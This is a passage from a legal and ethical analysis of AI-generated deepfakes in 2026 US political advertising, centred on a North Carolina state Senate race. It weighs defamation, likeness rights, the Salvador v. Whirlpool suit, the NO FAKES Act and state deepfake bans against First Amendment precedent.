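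Lee argues that nobody could reasonably take the contortion of Bichler's leg as fact, which is what the jury found about Falwell's outhouse scene. A court would very likely agree, and a claim for distress over the contortion would then fail. But *Falwell* gives Lee no extra protection for the narrator's claim about Bichler's supporters, which is a statement of fact subject to the ordinary defamation rules. The Court also decided only whether Falwell could collect money. It said that most people would doubtless find the parody gross and repugnant, so relying on the case doesn't show that an ad was decent.

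The technology also makes a difference. Rehnquist wrote that cartoonists had captured Lincoln's gangling posture and Theodore Roosevelt's teeth with an effect that photographers and portrait painters could not have achieved. He assumed that people can tell a cartoon from a photograph. A campaign can now make a cartoonist's exaggerations look like a photograph or news footage. That probably wouldn't matter for an impossible yoga pose. For a more ordinary fake, the jury would face a serious question about whether viewers could reasonably take it as fact.

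### Invented scenes

Lee's test gives its clearest result on an ad by his own party in his own state. In October 2026 the National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC), which works to elect Republicans to the US House, paid for an ad against Jamie Ager, a Democrat running in western North Carolina. *Republicans defend AI drag queen attack ad amid backlash* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the committee used AI to show Ager dancing with the Asheville drag performer Nova at a barn dance attended by children. Bitzer noted that the ad starts with the introduction from one of Ager's real ads, adds a pride flag behind him, and has no AI label.

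The ad cites an article about a fantasy-themed festival that Ager's family farm hosted in May 2019. The festival's public listing included puppeteers, fire dancers, and a drag and advocacy group called the Beer City Sisters, but Ager's campaign said the group never came. The NRCC named two performers who had supposedly appeared, but gave fact-checkers at the Raleigh *News & Observer* no evidence that either had. Nova said she had never met Ager or visited his property. The NRCC stood by the ad and said it complied with North Carolina law.

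Everything in the barn dance scene could have happened. The makers mixed it with material from a genuine ad, cited a source for it and did not disclose that it was fake. A viewer could reasonably conclude that Ager danced with Nova in front of children. The ad fails Lee's test, even though Ager, like Bichler, speaks no invented words in the scene.

An ad can show a politician dancing without being deceptive. In January 2026 Ken Paxton, then running for the Senate in Texas, posted a video of his Republican rival John Cornyn dancing with the Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett. In the post, which The Texas Tribune (2026) quoted, Paxton explained that Cornyn had called Crockett his "dance partner". Small text at the end of the ad described some of the video as AI satire that "does not represent real events". Whether this ad is caricature depends partly on who is watching. Viewers who understand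 the joke take the dance as a claim that Cornyn was too friendly with Democrats, but someone who misses both the joke and the small text may think the two really went dancing.

The same is true of an ad in a Kentucky primary that showed the Republican congressman Thomas Massie in a romance with two prominent left-wing Democrats, Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The ad opened with a label describing it as satirical, and few Republican primary voters would have believed in the romance. But it also included realistic footage of the three having dinner. Politicians from different parties do have dinner together, so someone who tuned in after the label could have believed that part.

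Democrats made fewer of these ads. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated ads through October 11 and $137 million spent on them, mostly by Republicans, according to an Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026). By late October Democrats were avoiding such ads and citing them as proof that Republicans didn't care about the truth, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026).

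Some Democrats used AI all the same. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, posted a video of Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs. The scene is physically possible, but anyone who follows the news even slightly knows it didn't happen. Crockett's own Senate campaign is a more awkward case for Democrats. Axios reported that she used AI to enlarge the crowd in one of her ads, and Dale reported that her campaign wouldn't give Texas reporters a direct answer about it. The ad ridicules nobody, but by Lee's test it is worse than the yoga ad, because voters treat crowd size as evidence of a candidate's popularity.

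### Invented words

Collins's video of Ossoff relies on absurd speech, whereas Lee relied on an absurd pose. Collins's team animated Ossoff's official Senate portrait and gave him an AI-generated voice. The fake senator says he has just voted to keep the government shut down. He adds that people say this will hurt farmers, but he wouldn't know because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram". Ossoff did vote that way, but Collins's campaign wrote the entire speech.

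Politicians do say surprising and foolish things, so nobody can rule out a sentence the way they can rule out a pose. Collins could argue that no senator would talk like this, but that wouldn't make the speech as obviously false as Bichler's leg. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025) describes how its columnist heard about the video from a friend who was incredulous that Ossoff would say such things. The columnist thought the words were over the top, but also that it wasn't entirely clear whether the clip was authentic. The video had a small AI label, but people watching on a phone could see it only if they opened the video to full screen and then tapped again to remove a caption that covered it.

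One friend's confusion shows that Lee's second premise isn't true of this video, though it doesn't show how many people were fooled. Lee would presumably reject the video, since he wrote that nobody should use AI to make voters believe a person said something they never said. Other Republicans were less willing to commit. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) asked Georgia's leading Senate campaigns to promise not to mislead voters with deepfakes that fabricate an opponent's words or actions, and only Ossoff's agreed without qualification.

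### Real words in a synthetic mouth

Lee's test works least well when the words are real but the footage isn't. North Carolina had such a case in 2022, though it may not have involved AI. A political action committee called Old North PAC ran an ad in which Bo Hines, a Republican candidate for Congress, seems to mouth the words "I'm a lot more liberal on certain social issues". Hines had said this to a newspaper in 2017, when he played football at Yale. No recording existed, so the PAC used a voice actor. Anderson's *Hines' challenge raises question* quotes a text message from the journalism professor Amanda Sturgill, who thought the PAC had just slowed down real footage of him but still considered the ad misleading.

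Nobody disputed the quotation. By 2022, though, Hines was campaigning as a hardliner, and a viewer could wrongly think he had called himself liberal during that campaign.

The 2024 ad against Robinson handled this problem better than most. It used a synthetic image and voice, but for the first five seconds it filled the screen with a notice that neither was real and that Robinson had said and done everything in the ad. Robinson's campaign called the ad a smear full of "fake AI clips". But if the notice was accurate, viewers who read it learned that the fake footage showed things Robinson had really said and done. The crude graphics also made confusion unlikely.

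The NRSC's video of Talarico, posted on March 11, 2026, is much more convincing. For most of its 85 seconds, a lifelike Talarico reads out old Twitter posts, most of them from 2021. A narrator calls it a "dramatic reading" at the beginning and the end. The words "AI GENERATED" stay in a bottom corner almost throughout, mostly in small, faint text. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, told Dale that he didn't notice them when he first watched. Common Dreams' *'This Should Be Illegal'* (2026) quotes the co-president of the campaign group Public Citizen as saying that voters have no realistic way of knowing that such representations are fake.

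A person familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that these were Talarico's real words and that the committee had only "visualized" them, but the video also adds remarks that there is no evidence he ever made. The fake Talarico admires his own posts, saying things like "oh, this one is so touching". After a line about radicalised white men and terrorism he adds "So true", as Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reported. The committee's defender had no comment on these additions. These short remarks present posts from years ago as opinions he is proud of in 2026, and on this point the video fails Lee's test outright. Paxton later released his own ad with an AI-generated Talarico, which combined real remarks, changed some of the wording and in places removed the context.

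The NRSC's ad against Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, is harder to judge. It shows a shirtless, AI-generated Platner reading Reddit posts that the real Platner wrote 10 to 15 years earlier. An AI label appears in the lower right corner. Platner says he regrets the posts and wrote them to provoke people. The political scientist Ron Schmidt told the Bangor Daily News (2026) that viewers might think the video and audio were real, even though the ad describes itself as a re-enactment.

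Lee's wording doesn't settle the Platner case. He said nobody should make voters believe that a person "said something they never said". The ad meets that standard if typing a post counts as saying it, but this reading is too permissive, because an accurate quotation can still mislead people about when or how someone said it. If "said" means that Platner read the posts aloud on camera, the ad fails, but so would any convincing re-enactment, even a harmless one.

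A more useful approach is to compare the video with a printed quotation that gives the date and source, and ask what else the video would lead viewers to believe. They would think Hines was calling himself liberal as a candidate, and that Talarico is delighted with his old posts. For Platner, it depends on whether viewers realise how old the posts are and that he has disowned them. An actor's reading carries less of this risk, because viewers can see that the actor isn't the candidate and don't treat the smile or tone of voice as evidence about him. Brennen is right that an actor can deceive people too, but a campaign that uses a good deepfake has to work to keep viewers from making that mistake.

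This comparison still doesn't settle every case. The remark in the NRSC's Schumer video came from print, and no footage of him saying it existed, as KBIA's *Inside the current and future use of AI in political ads* (2025) noted. The committee therefore had to invent his expression, and it chose a grin. Someone reading the quote might also imagine him pleased with himself, and might be right. But without a recording, viewers can't check whether the grin exaggerates his mood or makes it up.

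## Use of a person's likeness without consent

Bichler could object to Lee's use of her likeness even if his ad deceived nobody. She told WHQR that opposing "the theft of a person's likeness to build a fantasy about her" is a defence of basic dignity, not censorship. She added that anyone with something to say about her should have the courage to say it without hiding behind a deepfake.

The strongest form of her argument is that people know each other by face and body, and each person normally decides what her own body does. A critic can describe Bichler, draw her or joke about her, and the result is plainly the critic's work. Lee's campaign showed what looks like Bichler herself, making movements the campaign chose in order to ridicule her. Viewers know she never made those movements, but they have still seen what looks like her body making them. She teaches yoga in the town where the ad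 ran, so some of those viewers may be her students.

Sexual deepfakes give this argument its best support because they wrong the person in them even when labelled. Minnesota's legislature voted almost unanimously in 2026 to ban technology that lets users make fake nudes of people without consent, according to MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the ban. In California, women are suing the company over sexual deepfakes of them made with Grok, and a federal judge has refused to pause that case, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported.

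Lee could answer that those pictures are wrong because they are sexual, which his ad wasn't. A case closer to Bichler's involves the basketball player LeBron James. 404 Media's *LeBron James' Lawyers Send Cease-and-Desist to AI Company Making Pregnant Videos* describes his lawyers' letter to the makers of a tool that people used to create AI videos of him, including some in which he is pregnant. Nobody could have believed the pregnancy videos either. Bichler therefore isn't alone in objecting to a fake too absurd to fool anyone, though the letter doesn't establish that James was right.

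### Control, humiliation and mockery

Bichler and the people who sided with her had at least three complaints about the pictures, and the complaints don't stand or fall together.

One harm of using a person's likeness without consent is that she loses control over it. Bichler could object even to a flattering video, such as one of her doing a perfect handstand, because she wouldn't have chosen to appear in it. Losing control can also change how people behave. DeAndrea Salvador, a Democratic state senator from the Charlotte area, found out in 2025 that an advertising agency had used AI to alter a talk she gave. She said in The Washington Post's *Deepfake of North Carolina lawmaker used in award-winning Whirlpool video* (2025) that she now hesitates before agreeing to speak anywhere that will film her, but a candidate for office can hardly avoid cameras.

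Whether a fake humiliates someone depends on what it shows and who sees it. The handstand wouldn't humiliate Bichler, but the leg around her arm might, and so might a cruel drawing of the same pose.

The third complaint, that Lee mocked Bichler as a woman and a yoga teacher, would apply to a cartoon too. The WHQR columnist thought the ad conspicuously tried to make her look physically ridiculous and also made fun of yoga. Whether the ad was sexist is less clear. Campaigns in 2026 also used AI to show male candidates dancing or taking their shirts off, and in 2024 Lee's campaign had called David Hill, a doctor, a "quack liberal". But ridiculing a woman's body has long been a way to avoid taking her seriously.

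An AI label does very little for any of these. It can spare someone the embarrassment of viewers thinking she did what the video shows. That matters for a realistic fake, but hardly at all for an impossible pose. A label can't restore Bichler's control over her likeness, since it only confirms that the campaign used it. It also doesn't make a joke less sexist or less insulting to yoga teachers. The label on Lee's ad, which called the clips "silly", may even have added to the ridicule.

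The candidates also seemed to disagree about what the ad contained. Bichler objected to Lee "making my body and my voice do absolutely anything that he chooses". As a description of the ad, this is accurate only about her body, because she never speaks in it, as Lee pointed out. She may instead have meant what Lee had the power to do, and in that case she was right, because a candidate leaves plenty of recordings that someone could use to copy her voice.

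### Cartoons, impersonators, actors and photographs

If using a person's likeness without consent were always wrong, political cartoons would be wrong too. The WHQR columnist mentioned the editorial cartoons in *The Pender-Topsail Post & Voice*, a local newspaper, which often mock county politicians. Those politicians can't block the cartoons, and few people think they should be able to. Bichler therefore needs a narrower principle, perhaps that nobody should show a realistic copy of a person doing things she never did unless she has given permission.

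This principle allows cartoons, because a drawing doesn't pass for the person's own body. It also allows impersonators. When Tina Fey played Sarah Palin on *Saturday Night Live* in 2008, the audience saw Fey's body and heard her voice. Fey arguably misled more people than Lee's video did, since many later believed that Palin had said "I can see Russia from my house". Yet it would be odd to say that Fey took control of Palin's body, which suggests that deception and loss of control are separate problems.

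An actress in a filmed re-enactment would likewise use her own body to make the joke. The sketch might be just as unkind, but Bichler couldn't say that Lee was moving her around on screen.

Real photographs and footage are harder for her. Campaigns pick the frame in which an opponent is blinking, and WHQR noted that editors can make someone seem to laugh at a memorial. That edit uses the person's real body to show her doing something she didn't do, and it also deceives people. By most standards it is worse than the yoga ad, but voters have put up with such tactics for decades.

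Bichler could reply that the edit is wrong too, and that people have got used to it. She could also point out that an editor who wants to show her laughing at a memorial needs footage of her laughing, so her opponents are somewhat limited by what she has done on camera. With a video model, they need only a few photographs and a description.

Two videos from her own side would also violate her principle: Gavin Newsom's video of Trump officials crying in handcuffs and the 2024 ad against Mark Robinson. The columnist couldn't recall anyone in either party worrying at the time about the ethics of using Robinson's likeness. That may be because the graphics were so poor, or Robinson had few sympathisers by then.

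### Whether AI differs in kind

Like others in the area, the WHQR columnist felt that invented footage is fundamentally different from a misused photograph. The columnist raised this with John Coleman, who works on AI and free expression as legislative counsel for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group. The columnist suggested that the brain might process a realistic AI image differently from a cartoon or a cardboard cut-out, and that if so, even a satirical AI video that defamed nobody might not get the protection that other speech gets.

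Coleman was sympathetic but disagreed, saying this would amount to treating the use of AI as "de facto defamation". He also said that the printing press, photography and radio had each let people spread bad speech faster and in forms that were harder to check. His reply was part of FIRE's broader case against regulating political deepfakes. The columnist found his reply sensible but still felt that AI is "a new beast, somehow".

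The suggestion about the brain doesn't help Bichler much. Even if people do process realistic images differently, they presumably process ordinary film that way too, including film of a good lookalike. Footage of real people doing things they never did also predates AI. For *Forrest Gump* (1994), a Hollywood effects team altered archive film so that John F. Kennedy appeared to chat with the main character. A state Senate campaign can now do something similar for an attack ad. The difference seems to be that such footage is now cheaper and easier to make, though a large enough drop in cost can create a problem that hardly existed before.

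Coleman's history is also less reassuring than he made it sound, because one of those earlier fears led to new law. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a legal right to privacy, partly because new cameras could photograph people who had not agreed to sit for a portrait. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose picture a flour company had printed on its advertising posters. The decision was so unpopular that the following year the state legislature banned such uses of a person's picture in advertising and trade, without restricting photography itself.

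Laws of this kind let people sue over the use of their likeness without proving that anyone lied about them. This partly answers Coleman's remark about defamation, since Bichler could object to the use of her likeness without calling it defamation.

### What North Carolina law offers

North Carolina lets people sue for appropriation of their name or likeness, which broadly means using it for one's own benefit without permission. The main precedent is *Flake v. Greensboro News Co.*, a 1938 state Supreme Court case. A newspaper ad for bread had shown the singer Nancy Flake in a bathing suit, after someone confused her photograph with another performer's. The court reasoned that a person's face, like their name, has value to an advertiser. It held that Flake had a claim even if she couldn't prove a loss, but that she could then recover only a token sum.

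The right of publicity, which lets people control certain uses of their name, image or voice, developed from cases like this and mostly covers commercial uses. In a typical recent case, the singer Dua Lipa sued Samsung in May 2026 for printing her picture on television boxes, according to Ars Technica's *Samsung made a “mockery” of Dua Lipa by putting her picture* (2026). Whether a use is commercial can matter more than how the likeness was made. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue over a car commercial in which a hired singer imitated her voice. A comedian who did the same impression to make fun of Midler would have faced much less legal risk.

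Bichler's lawyer could argue that Lee's ad counts as advertising and that he used her likeness for his own benefit, to win an election. But courts usually look for exploitation of the value of a person's identity, as Samsung allegedly did with Lipa's fame. Lee's ad attacked Bichler's reputation rather than trading on it, and a judge would very probably treat it as political speech because it was part of a campaign for public office. *Hustler v. Falwell* would also make it harder for her to win a suit over the distress the ad caused.

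She couldn't rely on a "false light" claim either. Some states let people bring this claim over publicity that misrepresents them in a highly offensive way, even if it doesn't damage their reputation. North Carolina's Supreme Court refused to recognise such claims in *Renwick v. News & Observer* (1984), partly because of the risk to free speech.

### Salvador and the Whirlpool video

Salvador serves in the same state Senate as Lee did, and she has a much better claim than Bichler. In 2018 she gave a TED Talk about energy costs for poorer Americans. DM9, an advertising agency in São Paulo, later used part of the talk in a two-minute video for Consul, Whirlpool's Brazilian appliance brand. The video explained how people could pay for efficient appliances with the money they would save on electricity.

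In the talk, Salvador said that low-income and rural Americans can spend 20 or even 30 percent of their income on energy. The video makes her appear to say that the average electricity bill in low-income communities in São Paulo is 30 percent of monthly income, and DM9 altered her slides to match. The Washington Post reported that Salvador learned of the video in June 2025, when strangers in Brazil sent her emails with subject lines such as "Is this you?" She first thought the emails were a phishing scam.

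By then the video had won two awards at the Cannes Lions advertising festival. DM9 returned them, apologised and removed its chief creative officer. Salvador sued on August 20, 2025, in a case Law360 lists as *Salvador v. Omnicom Group, Inc. et al* (2025). According to Route Fifty's *North Carolina lawmaker sues over AI-generated ad campaign* (2025), the defendants include Whirlpool and the marketing company Omnicom, which owns DM9's agency network, DDB.

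According to Courthouse News' *North Carolina state senator sues over AI-manipulated ad* (2025), the state senator accuses Whirlpool, Omnicom and DM9 of misappropriating her likeness, engaging in unfair and deceptive trade practices, and violating the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising. She says the video made her appear to endorse Whirlpool's products. Whirlpool says it didn't know that anyone had altered her remarks. Whirlpool and Omnicom argue that the video did not materially harm her reputation, and DM9 says the video never aired in Brazil.

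The case has been stuck on whether it belongs in North Carolina. Whirlpool and Omnicom have their headquarters elsewhere, and they say the video was for Brazilians. Hoodline's *Charlotte Senator Snags Early Win In AI Deepfake Ad Showdown* (2026) reported that at a hearing in May 2026 the judge allowed Salvador's lawyers to request certain records and question up to five witnesses on this issue, but didn't rule on the companies' motion to dismiss. If the court decides the case doesn't belong in North Carolina, it won't decide whether the companies misused Salvador's likeness. In Axios' *North Carolina senator sues over AI-generated likeness in Whirlpool ad*, Salvador said she has also looked into suing in France, Ireland and the UK.

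The video presented Salvador as an expert rather than ridiculing her, and what it had her say about poverty was close to her own views. She has a better legal case than Bichler because the companies allegedly used her authority to help sell appliances and viewers could easily believe she had agreed, whereas nobody would think Bichler had endorsed Lee. Bichler would have the better case if humiliation mattered most in law.

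There are good reasons to treat a commercial ad differently from a political one. Whirlpool could have hired a willing expert, so the public would have lost nothing if the company had needed Salvador's consent. Lee couldn't run against Bichler without talking about her, and if he needed her permission to depict her, she could grant it only to her admirers. American courts also give commercial advertising less protection than political speech, and governments may ban misleading commercial ads outright.

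This explains why Bichler can't veto criticism, but she didn't ask to. Lee could have made both of his claims, and called her bonkers, while showing an ordinary photograph of her. A rule against realistic moving copies of a person would still have allowed that. But it would have stopped him from making the joke the way he wanted, and American judges are usually reluctant to let the government choose how a political speaker makes a point.

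### The NO FAKES Act

Legislators have mostly kept this distinction in new likeness laws. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects voices against AI copying, allows commentary, criticism, satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. California's older publicity statute exempts uses in connection with "any political campaign" from its consent requirement.

The main federal proposal is the NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe). It would give everyone a right to control realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance. People and companies that make or distribute unauthorised copies would be liable (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). The sponsors include Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina (IPWatchdog, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One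 Step Closer to Passage*, 2026).

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reported that committee members Ted Cruz, Eric Schmitt and Mike Lee of Utah (not Bichler's opponent) raised First Amendment concerns. The American Civil Liberties Union and the technology trade group NetChoice opposed the bill. NetChoice argued that platforms would remove lawful material to avoid penalties, which could reach $750,000, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*. The bill still needed a full Senate vote, and Tech Jacks Solutions noted in June that the House committee hadn't yet taken up its own version. In early October, Walker reported that Congress still hadn't set a federal standard for AI deepfakes in campaigns.

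Even if Congress passes the act, it may not help someone in Bichler's position. The version that senators introduced in 2025 made exceptions for genuine commentary, criticism, satire and parody. The committee amended the 2026 bill before approving it, so the wording may change. But senators who worry about free speech are unlikely to want narrower exceptions. Lee would call his ad satire, and a court would probably agree.

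The bill also treats a likeness as intellectual property, which its owner can license to others for up to ten years at a time. That suits a singer who can charge for the use of her face. Bichler also used a property term, "theft", but she wasn't complaining that Lee had failed to pay her.

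## Bans on political deepfakes and the First Amendment

Under a likeness law, Bichler herself would have had to sue Lee. A ban makes publishing certain deepfakes an offence, so prosecutors or election officials can act even if the person in the video doesn't complain. Minnesota, Texas and Maryland have bans. North Carolina doesn't, but its legislators have proposed several, and one of them would clearly have made Lee's ad a crime.

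### State and federal rules

By early September 2026, 31 states had passed laws on AI in political messages, according to National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) figures reported by WHQR. Twenty-eight require AI labels and the other three have bans. In August, Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* put the number at around 29, also citing NCSL. Axios probably counted only laws in effect. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also counts 31 laws but notes that courts have blocked California's and Hawaii's, which leaves 29.

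NCSL's count of three states with bans seems right. MultiState lists Oregon as a fourth, but Oregon's 2024 law lets campaigns use synthetic media if they disclose it.

Congress has passed no similar law for elections. Its first deepfake law, the Take It Down Act, deals with intimate images shared without consent. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law in federal races, considered a rule on deepfakes but decided against it in September 2024. It said AI already falls under an old prohibition, which bars federal candidates from fraudulently pretending to speak for an opponent in a way that damages that opponent. Lee was running for a state office, and his ad didn't pretend to come from Bichler.

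The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has done slightly more. In January 2024 a political consultant arranged robocalls in which an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice discouraged New Hampshire voters from voting in the state's primary. The next month the FCC ruled that existing limits on robocalls apply to AI voices, as Recording Law's *Maryland Deepfake Laws* notes. The FCC also proposed requiring broadcasters to announce when a political ad contains AI-generated content, but it hasn't adopted that rule. As of June 2026, federal law still didn't regulate these ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

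### The three bans

| | Minnesota | Texas | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a deepfake | Video, images or audio so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them | Video that appears to show a real person doing something that never happened | Video, images or audio that an ordinary person would take for the real person |
| Required intent | To injure a candidate or influence an election | To deceive, and also to injure a candidate or influence an election | To sway a vote, mislead people about voting or affect a petition |
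| Period | A set time before an election (90 days in the 2023 text) | 30 days before an election | All year |
| Exception for satire | None in the text | None in the text | Yes |
| Maximum penalty, first offence | 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine | One year in jail and a $4,000 fine | Five years in prison and a $5,000 fine |

The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reprints part of the 2023 version of Minnesota's law. That version applied to anyone who knew, or reasonably should have known, that they were spreading a deepfake without the depicted person's consent. In 2024 the legislature raised the standard to knowledge or reckless disregard. It also shortened the period the law covers before a general election, which now starts with absentee voting, about six and a half weeks before the election. The law covers only fakes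 that depend on technology, so a campaign can still hire an impersonator. A convicted candidate can lose the nomination or the office, which is probably a much bigger deterrent than the fine.

Texas passed its ban in 2019, before most people had heard of deepfakes. It covers only video, so a cloned voice on the radio would be legal under it. It also applies only shortly before an election, so it didn't cover the deepfake of James Talarico that national Republicans posted on March 11, 2026, nearly eight months before the November election.

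The Maryland ban is the newest and has the longest maximum sentence. The Maryland General Assembly's record shows that the state Senate passed its version 44 to 0, and the law took effect on June 1, 2026. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Election Law* (2026), the ban applies only if a person knowingly or recklessly uses a deepfake "to produce materially false information". The deepfake must also harm a voter, a potential voter or a petition, or its maker must intend it to. The law doesn't define harm to a voter. Tricking someone into voting for the wrong candidate may count, but the law doesn't list damage to the candidate as a harm.

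Maryland exempts satire and parody, as well as many broadcasters, news publishers and online platforms. Its elections administrator must publish accurate information after a credible report of a deepfake that misleads people about the election, and may ask a court to order the deepfake taken down. Only the state can enforce the law, so a candidate can't sue under it, according to Wiley Rein's alert.

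Lee's ad would probably have been legal in all three states. The Minnesota and Maryland laws apply only to deepfakes that a reasonable person would believe, and no reasonable person would believe the contortion. The Texas definition is looser and seems to cover the video, which appears to show Bichler doing something that never happened. But a Texas prosecutor would have to prove that the campaign made the video to deceive and released it in October or later.

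### North Carolina's bills

WHQR's column said a bipartisan House bill from "earlier this year" would make some deepfakes a crime and would likely cover Lee's ad. The wording it quoted comes from House Bill 934, but that bill is from 2025. UNC School of Government's *AI Regulatory Reform Act* (2025) reports that four representatives filed the bill on April 10, 2025, and that the House sent an amended version to its Election Law Committee on May 6. The bill has been there since.

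Had the bill passed on schedule, it would have applied from December 2025, well before the ad came out. Under the amended text of the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Regulatory Reform Act* (2025), a prosecutor would have needed to establish all of these points:

1. Lee's campaign digitally made or altered a video to show a real person acting in a way she didn't act. It did.
2. Bichler hadn't consented. She hadn't.
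3. The campaign acted knowingly, in order to harm her, injure a candidate or influence an election. Attack ads exist to do this, so the point would be easy to prove.
4. The campaign made the video with intent to deceive. This is doubtful, given the impossible pose and the joking label.
5. A reasonable person wouldn't know that the depiction is false. This fails for the contortion. It might succeed for the ordinary stretches at the start, but nobody would bring a case over those.
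6. The video isn't a work of artistic or newsworthy value, which includes commentary, criticism, satire and parody. The ad is at least criticism, and Lee would call it satire as well.

The ad therefore wouldn't have been a crime, and WHQR's reading looks wrong. The column quoted the parts of the bill that match the first and third points, which the ad does satisfy, but the House committee added the fifth and sixth points when it amended the bill. A conviction was a little easier to imagine under the original edition, which lacked those two points, though it too required an intent to deceive. A prosecutor might have argued that the campaign used the video to deceive voters about Bichler's supporters, but that seems strained because the definition concerns what the pictures show and the false claim was in the narration.

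Lee told WHQR that North Carolina should "regulate the deception, not the tool". The amended House Bill 934 comes close to doing that.

It is harder to say whether Lee's ad would have been covered by an earlier bill, Senate Bill 880, the North Carolina General Assembly's *No Deepfakes in Election Communication* (2024). One of its main sponsors was DeAndrea Salvador, the senator whose TED Talk an advertising agency altered in 2025. The bill would have applied for 90 days before an election. In 2026 that period would have begun on August 5, so it would have included Lee's ad. The bill covers realistic synthetic media that depicts a candidate "with the intent to injure the reputation of the candidate", and doesn't also require an intent to deceive.

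The media must also appear to a reasonable person to show someone "saying or doing something that did not actually occur in reality". Read literally, this describes the ad, because a reasonable viewer sees Bichler doing something that never occurred. The sponsors presumably meant that the viewer would think it had occurred, but the bill doesn't say that. Lee's label wouldn't have helped him, because the bill prescribes exact words that must stay on screen for the whole video. He would have had to rely on the bill's exception for satire and parody, which would probably have been enough.

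Senate Bill 880 provided only for civil fines, normally up to $1,000, and court orders to stop the ad, so Lee would not have committed a crime under it even without the exception. The bill went to the Senate rules committee in May 2024 and never became law.

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Omnibus Artificial Intelligence Protections* (House Bill 1161), filed in 2026, is much harsher. Under it, no candidate, committee or other sponsor "shall use artificial intelligence in any form of political advertisement", with no exception for ads that are labelled or meant as jokes. Under the bill, Lee's committee would have been guilty of a Class 1 misdemeanour, owed ten times what the ad cost to make and distribute, and been barred from raising money for two years. Bichler's campaign would have been equally guilty if a volunteer had used a chatbot to write a fundraising email, because the ban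 covers "writings".

The House referred this bill to its Appropriations Committee on May 4, 2026. It wasn't law when the ad ran; Recording Law's *North Carolina* (2026) confirms that the state had no election deepfake law in mid-2026. This bill is the only proposal that would plainly have made the ad a crime, and the one a court would be most likely to strike down.

### Why the First Amendment protects false political speech

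The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to restrict freedom of speech. Courts allow exceptions for a few kinds of speech, such as fraud, threats and defamation. Most other laws that restrict speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires them to serve a compelling government interest by the least restrictive means.

Judges usually accept that protecting elections is a compelling interest, so these cases tend to depend on how the law pursues it. A judge will ask whether the law also covers harmless speech, and whether a less restrictive measure would work about as well. House Bill 1161 would fail the first test because it forbids a candidate from using AI to brighten her own photograph.

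The main precedent for protecting lies under the First Amendment is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water board, told a public meeting in 2007 that he had received the Medal of Honor, though he had never served in the military. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about military decorations. The Supreme Court struck the act down by six votes to three.

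Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the six, rejected the idea that a statement loses protection just because it is false. Laws against fraud or perjury punish lies that do some further damage, but the Stolen Valor Act punished the lie itself, no matter where or why someone told it. Kennedy saw no clear limit to the subjects on which the government could punish false statements if it had that power. He also thought the law was unnecessary, because people had already exposed and ridiculed Alvarez and the government could publish a list of medal winners that anyone could check.

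Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, applied a less demanding test but agreed that the act failed it. Breyer wrote that a political lie can do more harm than most because it may change votes, but that prosecuting someone for one is also more dangerous because the prosecution may change the election result too.

Someone defending a ban could reply that Alvarez lied about himself in his own voice, while a convincing deepfake makes it look as if somebody else has spoken. Kennedy's opinion left intact the laws against impersonating government officials, and a realistic fake of a candidate is arguably closer to impersonation than to boasting. This is probably the best legal argument for a ban, but it applies only to fakes that people believe.

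The closest precedent for North Carolina is *Grimmett v. Freeman* (2023), decided by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. A 1931 state law made it a crime to publish a derogatory report about a candidate to hurt their chances, if the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In the 2020 race for attorney general, Josh Stein, who is now governor, ran an ad that blamed his opponent, Jim O'Neill, for untested rape kits. O'Neill complained to the state elections board, and the district attorney in Raleigh, Lorrin Freeman, eventually moved towards a prosecution. Stein's campaign asked the federal courts to block it.

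The Fourth Circuit held that the law was probably unconstitutional for two reasons. It covered even true statements if the speaker had been reckless about whether they were true. It also applied only to statements about candidates, so a speaker could tell equally damaging lies about a film star or an official who wasn't running. The judges reasoned that a state may punish defamation but can't single out the kind that matters most to politicians for special punishment.

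House Bill 934 avoids the first problem because it covers only false depictions. It partly avoids the second, since it would also protect private people from fakes made to harass or extort them. But a judge could object to its separate clause about injuring candidates and influencing elections. Senate Bill 880 and House Bill 1161 would be more vulnerable to a challenge because they deal only with campaign speech. Maryland is also in the Fourth Circuit, so a challenge to its ban would go to the same appeals court.

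### Rulings on deepfake laws

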